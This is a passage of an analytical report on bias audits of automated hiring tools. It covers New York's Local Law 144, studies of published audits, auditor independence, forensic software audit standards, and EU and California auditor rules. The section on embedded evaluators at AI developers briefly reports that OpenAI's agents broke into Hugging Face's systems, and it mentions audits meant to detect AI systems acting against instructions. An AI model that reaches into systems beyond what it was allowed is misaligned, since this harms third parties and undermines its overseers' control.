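For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and impact ratio for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a complete audit has 23 impact ratios. Including combinations such as Black women improves on the first outside audit of pymetrics, which left them out. The law does not require testing for age or disability, and the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

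Many tools only give scores, and the employer chooses a cut-off later. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants, and divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group. This can badly understate a disparity, because the ratio usually falls as the cut-off gets stricter. If two equally large groups have bell-curve scores with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.85, but if the employer interviewed only about the top 2% of applicants, the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be about 0.61.

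DCWP's rules include two invented audits as examples. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The rules present this as a properly conducted audit and don't mention any need to fix the tool. With groups this small, some of the disparity could easily be chance, but the rules don't require the auditor to test for that.

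The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers can pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed records of its own, however few, or has never used the tool before. The call centre could therefore publish an audit based almost entirely on applicants to warehouses and banks. As the pymetrics study showed, pooling can hide serious disparities in particular jobs.

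If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any standards for test data. Under its guidance, employers that don't collect demographic information can also use test data, which gives them little reason to start collecting it. Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from their names.

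### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. It does not have to send any of this to DCWP, which keeps no public collection of audits.

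Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and must describe the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, so a candidate may never see it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process "if available". DCWP states explicitly in its rules that employers don't have to offer an alternative, although some accounts of the law describe this provision as a right to opt out.

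The city's fines are $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. At $1,500 a day, using an unaudited tool for a year would cost $547,500, not counting fines for missing notices. That could matter to a small employer, but a large one might well fear it less than a discrimination lawsuit.

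### Publicity as the remedy

Since the law doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool, it depends on publicity to change employers' conduct. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with bad results. Those employers, worried about their reputation or about losing good candidates, are then supposed to demand fairer tools from their vendors. The audits also create work for specialist auditors, who spread better practices among their clients.

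Publicity can lead companies to reduce bias. After Gender Shades, the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named quickly improved their face analysis software. In that study, outsiders chose the products, ran the same test on all of them and announced which did worst. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the employer decides whether its tool needs an audit and which auditor to hire, and the audit may rely mostly on other companies' data. The law places no duties on the vendor, which is usually the only party able to change the model.

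It also puts a heavy burden on applicants. Somebody who needs a job is unlikely to turn one down because of an impact ratio of 0.78. Even an applicant who is offered a human reviewer instead can't tell whether that person is less biased, because employers don't have to publish selection rates for human decisions.

### Why missing audits don't prove violations

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how visible the audits were to their intended users. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (3%).

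The study cannot show whether the other employers were breaking the law. Where the students found no audit, the employer may not use this kind of software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the results private to reduce its legal risk. It may also have sent its notices by email, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are violations and others aren't, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

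The compliance rate is unknown because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 10% did, nearly half of those covered had published an audit, but if 80% did, only about 6% had. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but they don't establish how many employers give its output more weight than any other factor.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a regulator build a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fines for not publishing. Neither the city nor the federal government has offered employers protection from lawsuits over what their audits reveal. Published audits may therefore overrepresent favorable results. That would help explain why nearly all the ratios in Wright and colleagues' study were above 0.8, though unbiased tools would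 also produce high ratios.

### What auditors encountered

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed generally liked the law's aim but thought it worked poorly. Clients often began by asking whether an audit was a good use of money. The hardest part during an audit was getting the data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and can cite trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement to withhold them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary and said that getting usable data had required an aggressive approach.

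Some clients insisted that the auditor must have the wrong data when the first results looked bad. Others argued that their tools could not be biased because they had never recorded anyone's race or gender. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. Several auditors said that people in the field still inferred race and gender from names, although the rules forbid it.

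An auditor told the researchers that the guidance contains almost nothing about sampling, so a dishonest audit firm could easily pick rows from a client's data that "would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the interviews don't establish that anyone else did. But if it did happen, readers of the published summary would be unlikely to notice.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. The interviews also took place in the first six months of enforcement, when clients and auditors were still learning the rules. They are more useful for showing how an audit can go wrong even when everyone is trying to comply.

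### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for audit reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their figures against it.

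They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The two figures measure different things, because much of that software probably doesn't meet the law's definition and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that almost all ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can report many ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 4% of ratios were at or below 0.8. If every ratio independently had a 4% chance of being that low, 61% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one low ratio.

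For the same reason, the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparing racial categories or combinations of race and sex, which can be very small groups. None came from comparing men with women overall, where the groups are large. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was below four-fifths of a White group's. The remaining 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did badly. Chance could account for much of this, but nobody can say how much without significance tests.

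Often the data gives readers an even better reason to doubt the ratios, whether high or low:

| Type of data | Share of the 44 reports |
|---|---|
| Historical data | 75% |
| Test data | 16% |
| Not identifiable | 9% |

At least one audit based on test data used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which gives every large group a ratio close to 1.0. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Applicants can't learn anything from either audit about how the tool treats real people.

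Employers that used pooled historical data rarely disclosed how much of it came from their own applicants. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules on pooling could make this legal, but JetBlue's applicants may learn little from these figures about how the tools affect applicants at JetBlue.

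Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires its disclosure. In 62%, they could not identify the job, which the law doesn't require employers to disclose. They also found that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the comparison is with the most-selected group. This usually happened because the auditor had left a small group out of the comparison but still calculated a ratio for it.

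Researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. For the other 12, the employer may have stopped using the tool, stopped auditing it, or put the new report somewhere hard to find.

Despite these problems, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, though the law sets no passing standard and the race or sex of most applicants in those audits was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

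### How much missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the ratios and reports only their number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants who are known to be Black and 450 of 900 who are known to be White. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Another 40 applicants did not state their race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected every one of them, the selection rate for Black applicants was really 50/140, or 36%. If all 40 were Black and the tool selected every one, it was 90/140, or 64%. In general,

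s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

where n is the number of known applicants from the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Dividing both limits by the White selection rate of 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.71 to 1.29. The audit's apparently perfect score is compatible with a failure under the four-fifths rule.

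When the researchers applied this to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure describes an extreme case. People of every race skip questions about race, and a tool that selects half of all known applicants is unlikely to reject everyone who skips them. The worst case also can't be true for every group at once, because the same 40 people can't all be Black and all be Asian. The 70% includes ratios that were below 0.8 as published.

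A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 10% of known applicants are Black, so 4 of the 40 unknown applicants would be. Even if the tool rejected all 4, the selection rate would be 50/104 and the ratio 0.96. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That figure may be too high, because it assumes the tool rejected every missing applicant from the group, or too low, because some groups may be more reluctant to answer. Missing data therefore makes many of the audits inconclusive, though probably far fewer than 70% of the ratios are actually below 0.8.

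Much of this uncertainty would disappear if auditors also published the selection rate for applicants who did not state their race, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The law does not require this, but employers have the data because they know whether the tool selected each applicant. Suppose the tool selected 20 of these 40 applicants and rejected the other 20. At worst, all 20 rejected applicants were Black and none of the selected ones were, so the selection rate for Black applicants is at least 50/120, or 42%. If the White rate stays at 50%, the ratio can't be lower than 0.83.

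### The city's enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

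DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few. The comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

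Even a perfect hotline would miss the most serious cases, in which an employer skips both the audit and the notice that the law requires. Applicants usually learn from the notice that an employer uses an automated tool, so without it they have no reason to suspect a violation. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying, although DCWP told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

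DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies whose audits researchers had already found, and identified one possible violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the companies published the results. No tribunal had ruled on these, and one company may account for several. Still, honest disagreement alone does not easily explain the gap, because DCWP had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

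These were also the easiest companies to check, since they had published something. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's office concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. But it cited limited resources and declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells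 these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account includes both the promises and the refusals.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division for data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Most of the other priorities it lists are consumer issues, such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Levine's arrival makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but a larger staff won't help much unless the department also starts looking for employers that have published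 nothing.

### The case for a flawed first law

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly, but that without it "none of the other pancakes would be better". The comparison has some merit, because before the law hardly any employer published how its hiring software treated different groups. By November 2024 there were 116 audits, and researchers had put them into a public data set. Much of the evidence against the law exists because it required employers to publish applicant numbers and disclose how many people they had left out.

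The law also created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, but three produced more than half of the 44 reports (Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%). Some auditors used the required audit to interest clients in broader work, such as staff training and better record-keeping, which often paid better. One auditor said that writing a single document about a company's AI system had helped ordinary employees see that they could have a say in how the company used it. This is a real but modest benefit, though it is reported by people who sell the service.

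The law was supposed to protect applicants, but nobody has shown that it has. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. No study has compared hiring before and after the law took effect, and the published ratios are too unreliable to show a trend.

Several of the faults have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all audits in one public place. This would make missing audits easier to spot, though the city would still have to stop employers from deciding for themselves that the law doesn't cover them. Auditors could also report disparities at every cut-off instead of only at the median. Groves and colleagues want future laws to place duties on vendors, who have the data and can change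 the models.

Under the present rules, requiring a passing score could make the audits worse. An employer that had to reach 0.8 would have a strong incentive to pool its records with those of more diverse employers, leave out a year with unfavorable results or argue for using test data. With randomly generated scores, it would almost certainly pass for every large group. The city would have to tighten the rules on data before a required score could protect anyone.

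## Who audits the auditors: independence, standards and licensing

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check their hiring tools, but employers choose and pay the auditor. Auditors may lose clients by reporting bad results, and will probably get more work if they pick lenient methods.

Nobody has to be dishonest for this to distort the results. Suppose the vendor of the call centre's software asks five audit firms how they would test it. Some would pool all the jobs, and others would test each job separately. If each firm independently has a 30% chance of proposing a method that the tool would pass, the chance that at least one of them does is

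1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The vendor hires that firm, which then carries out its method faithfully and reports a good result.

Payment also matters after the vendor has chosen an auditor. Some of New York's auditors earn more from training and advice than from audits, so they lose more than the audit fee if a client leaves over a bad result. The company can also limit what the auditor examines. Because pymetrics had paid its auditors in advance, it could not punish them by withholding money. But they had agreed not to question its choice of test, and that restriction mattered more than the advance payment.

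Even an auditor who takes no money from the company may depend on it for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among organisations that evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to see its next model, so they have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. An auditor of hiring tools who needs a vendor's applicant records every year has much the same incentive.

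### What changed after Enron

Accountants have faced this conflict for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in separate partnerships and overstating its profits by almost $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a serious dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee. Andersen had also advised on some of the partnerships it then had to audit, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation approached.

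Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Audit firms may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives whose figures the auditor will check, hires the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them.

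The audited company still pays its auditor, however, and the reforms apparently did not end the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example of auditors "rubber stamping" their clients' claims.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that audits could be paid for by a regulator's fund, an industry-wide levy or insurers, among other options. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate audit. But an insurer that covers employers against discrimination lawsuits has a financial reason to care only about disparities that lead to successful claims, since those that applicants never discover cost it nothing. The researchers recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well any of them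 works. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a bigger market for audits, but they are right that the source of the money deserves more research.

Accountants have detailed, widely accepted rules on when a sale counts as revenue and how to value a debt, so even when two competent auditors disagree, they are applying the same rules. Bias auditors have no agreed rule on whether to compare selection rates or error rates, which cut-off to use, whether to pool jobs, or what to do when 60% of applicants have not stated their race. An oversight board could therefore punish a bias auditor for inventing data, but would struggle to punish one for choosing a lenient method, because that breaks no rule.

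Bias audits also differ from financial audits in who relies on them. Investors in a listed company want accurate accounts, elect its directors and can sue when they lose money. Job applicants rely on a bias audit but have no vote on who conducts it, and most never read it.

### How a standard can permit weak audits

Agreed standards would help only if they were strict enough. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a field that already has a formal audit standard. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse complicated DNA samples, such as a swab with DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. The result depends partly on an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample.

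A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. These tests are internal audits, because the laboratory is checking a tool it wants to use. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for them, ASB 018, in 2020. Its central aim is for each laboratory to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably and use it only for those. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

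Jin and colleagues took the five audit reports they could find in a public repository, from four laboratories, and compared them with the standard. All five concern STRmix, which its creators say 91 American laboratories use. The researchers read each requirement in the most permissive way and concluded that all five audits could count as compliant. They then compared the audits with what the standard was supposed to achieve:

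| Aim of the standard | What the audits did |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst's decisions | Two audits measured error rates with the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Judge the results against specifications set beforehand | The reports often called results "high" or "expected" without defining acceptable performance |
| Test enough samples of enough types | One audit checked the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample, and all five measured accuracy only on one-person samples |
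| Set limits on which samples the laboratory may analyse | None of the audits set such a limit |

Using the true number of contributors can make the software look better than it will be in practice. One New York City audit used analysts' estimates instead. The analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the report linked several wrong results to such mistakes. The Maryland State Police audit used the true numbers and still found that the software missed up to 16% of real contributors in some tests. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

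The standard permits this mainly because its wording is vague. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but neither word requires them to measure anything in particular. They must perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard doesn't define the word. It also lists accuracy and the analyst's inputs as separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore comply by measuring accuracy with perfect inputs and separately testing whether wrong inputs raise or lower the result, without learning how often an analyst's mistake produces a wrong answer.

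It is also unclear who did some of the work. A memo in the Colorado audit indicates that the software's developers supplied the summary and the data. ASB 018 doesn't clearly forbid this, because many of its requirements specify what a study must include but not who must carry it out.

This evidence shows what the standard allows better than what it has caused. Three of the audits were finished before the standard existed, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. An official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Given the number of laboratories using STRmix, there are probably around a hundred such reports, and five from a voluntary repository may not be typical. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses on this kind of evidence. Still, anyone can read the standard and confirm that its wording is as loose as described.

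The case also shows that audit washing can happen without anyone lying. A laboratory can truthfully tell a court that its audit complies with a national standard. The judge has good reason to find that reassuring, but may not know how little the standard required. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards, including ASB's, in favor of admitting the software's results. Without the standard, a judge might have asked more questions about the tests themselves.

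A loose standard for hiring audits could do the same. If it required auditors to "address adverse impact" and, separately, to "include data from representative jobs", an auditor could comply by calculating one pooled impact ratio and attaching a list of the jobs. A stricter standard would require the auditor to calculate the ratio for each job with at least 200 applicants, using the employer's actual cut-off, and to write down beforehand which result counts as a failure. Jin and colleagues recommend being this precise about who does the work, the minimum they must do and the steps in between. They also want standards bodies to involve people who will challenge the results, such as defence lawyers, because the users of a standard tend to ask for flexibility. In hiring, these people could include lawyers for rejected applicants.

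### European and international rules for paid auditors

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with the conflict of interest more directly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they have met their duties, which include assessing whether their services create systemic risks to fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination.

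The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not.

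These rules would have prohibited much of Andersen's relationship with Enron, but a platform still chooses its own auditor and can pick a lenient one. The act's main protection against this is that the European Commission can investigate platforms itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed such an investigation. A platform with a favorable audit therefore still risks a fine, while a New York employer with a favorable audit faces little such risk, at least from the department that enforces the city's audit law.

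ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what a certifier's auditors must know, to the general impartiality rules that already apply to certifiers in other fields. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to check certifiers.

This should make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell certificates. It doesn't fix the certificates' main weakness on bias, which is that even a competent and impartial certifier has no maximum disparity to enforce.

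### California's register of AI auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Many descriptions of them are out of date because legislators removed important parts shortly before the final votes.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. An audit of how an employer prevents its hiring software from breaking California's discrimination laws could well qualify. It is less clear whether an audit that only calculates impact ratios would qualify, since it measures results instead of controls.

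Registered auditors must publish a description of their methods, though they can black out trade secrets. They may not audit a system they helped to design or run, or assign anyone who worked for the company on the audited matter in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company during it. The final law left out an earlier version's ban on auditors taking such a job for a year afterwards. The company can still pay the auditor, because the law does not treat reasonable payment in itself as a conflict of interest. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

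California's law requires the audit report to describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful, since readers of some of New York's published audits could not tell even what data the auditor had used. But the California auditor only has to give the report to the audited company, and no one has to publish it.

That also weakens enforcement. The agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But a company that paid for a lenient audit is unlikely to complain about it, and the applicants it harmed may never see the report. The most likely complainants are the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

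The second law, SB 813, concerns a more select group of auditors, independent verification organisations, which the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the findings.

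In the version that legislators debated in July, a seven-member standards commission would have written a minimum standard covering compliance with state law and an advanced one recognising systems that went well beyond it. The final law drops the commission and the two levels, and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An even earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified systems some protection in court, through a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but isn't conclusive.

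Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. SB 813 states this explicitly, and AB 1405 regulates only those who conduct audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls that law's framework voluntary.

Compared with the older systems, California has written conflict rules for a market that it has not required anyone to use:

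| | US financial audits | EU Digital Services Act | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes, for listed companies | Yes, for the largest platforms | No |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the auditor sell it other services? | Most kinds are banned | Not on related matters, for 12 months before and after | Only if this would not impair independence |
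| Who checks the auditors? | A board that inspects them regularly | No dedicated inspectorate | An agency that may respond to complaints |

Supporters argue that rules for auditors have to come first. The Alliance for Secure AI told legislators that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the July version. The committee also listed California bills that had failed to introduce compulsory audits or had dropped them. An early version of one of these, SB 503, which deals with biased AI in health care, would have required outside audits. Another bill, AB 1018, would make developers of systems used for consequential decisions about people hire independent auditors, and was still awaiting a state Senate vote in July. Trade associations had objected that the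 AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of conduct. A register of auditors removes part of that objection. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told CIO Dive that she considers the laws a first step towards a system with more required audits.

Opponents think California is moving too early. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told MLex (2026) that national and international standards are still developing, and that a separate Californian system adds fragmentation. TechNet, another trade association, warned legislators about conflicting state definitions of best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand every industry that uses AI. The Chamber's objection no longer applies because the commission was dropped, and TechNet's is much weaker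 now that the advanced standard has been dropped too.

BSA's criticism has some merit, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for bias they mostly aren't. Early registration could even make audit washing easier, since "registered with the State of California" can make a weak audit look credible. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but the auditor's clients might not repeat it. The register still seems worth having, because the bill forbids the most obvious conflicts of interest and a future law that requires audits will need a list of people who may conduct them.

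Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers of the most capable AI models to hire outside auditors, MLex reports. The annual audits cover the developers' plans for managing catastrophic risks, not hiring tools. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of these developers, supported the Illinois law and both Californian ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers of the most capable models now let outsiders work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October, six people from METR started work at Anthropic. They have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

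Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents embedded evaluators as a way to be accountable for information the company can't publish because doing so would help malicious actors or competitors. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI also brought in embedded evaluators in November. Its earlier investigation with METR staff, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, had been much narrower.

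This kind of access can reveal things that no outsider would find. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed that figure. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence, but readers still learned that the public wording had made the result sound more reassuring than it was.

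Critics doubt that the arrangement can survive a real conflict. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

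Gyges wrote this a month before the evaluators moved in, so it criticizes the plan, not their work. METR's correction of the "factor of 2" claim is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but that disagreement was over wording and doesn't show what would happen if METR's findings threatened to delay an important product. The criticism is strongest on authority. Without a law that guarantees access, evaluators who want to stay have a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell how tactful they have been.

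Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should at least tell readers how much they took on trust. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", the top two of which they consider impossible for now. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses one system. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out any serious deception by the company. With a similar label on New York's bias audits, applicants could see whether the auditor had verified the vendor's records or accepted them unchecked.

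These arrangements mainly concern safety and security, such as cyberattacks, stolen models and AI systems that act against instructions. Brundage and colleagues do not list discrimination among the risks their audits would cover, although it could fall under unintended behaviour. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic also wouldn't see how an employer uses Claude, the company's AI model, to rank applicants, or who gets rejected.

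Audits of hiring bias may face less of a trade-off between deep access and independence. Finding out whether a developer is hiding a dangerous capability may take months of work inside the company, but an auditor measuring selection rates mainly needs plenty of applicant records, as the experiments on access suggested. A regulator with the power to demand those records could pass them to an auditor whom the vendor did not choose and does not pay.

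## Anti-discrimination law: liability after harm has occurred

A court can order an employer to pay the people it wrongly rejected, which is a stronger penalty than the embarrassment a published audit can cause. The threat of having to pay is also supposed to protect future applicants by giving companies a reason to test their software before using it.

How good a reason depends on the sums involved. Suppose the call centre's ranking tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, and the call centre hires one in ten of the people it advances. If the tool had advanced women at the men's rate, about 12 more women would have got jobs. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination, victims of disparate impact can get back pay and usually legal fees. They can't get the punitive damages that courts may award for intentional discrimination.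 If the jobs pay $35,000, a year's back pay comes to at most

12 × $35,000 = $420,000

If testing and fixing the tool costs $30,000, it saves the call centre money only when the chance of losing such a lawsuit is above 7%. Few rejected applicants sue, so the real chance may well be lower. But a vendor with 300 similar clients could face claims of up to $126 million over the same tool, so spending $30,000 would be worthwhile even if the chance of losing were 0.03%. The financial case for testing and fixing the tool therefore depends largely on whether applicants can sue vendors as well as employers.

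### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with the work. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that now apply.

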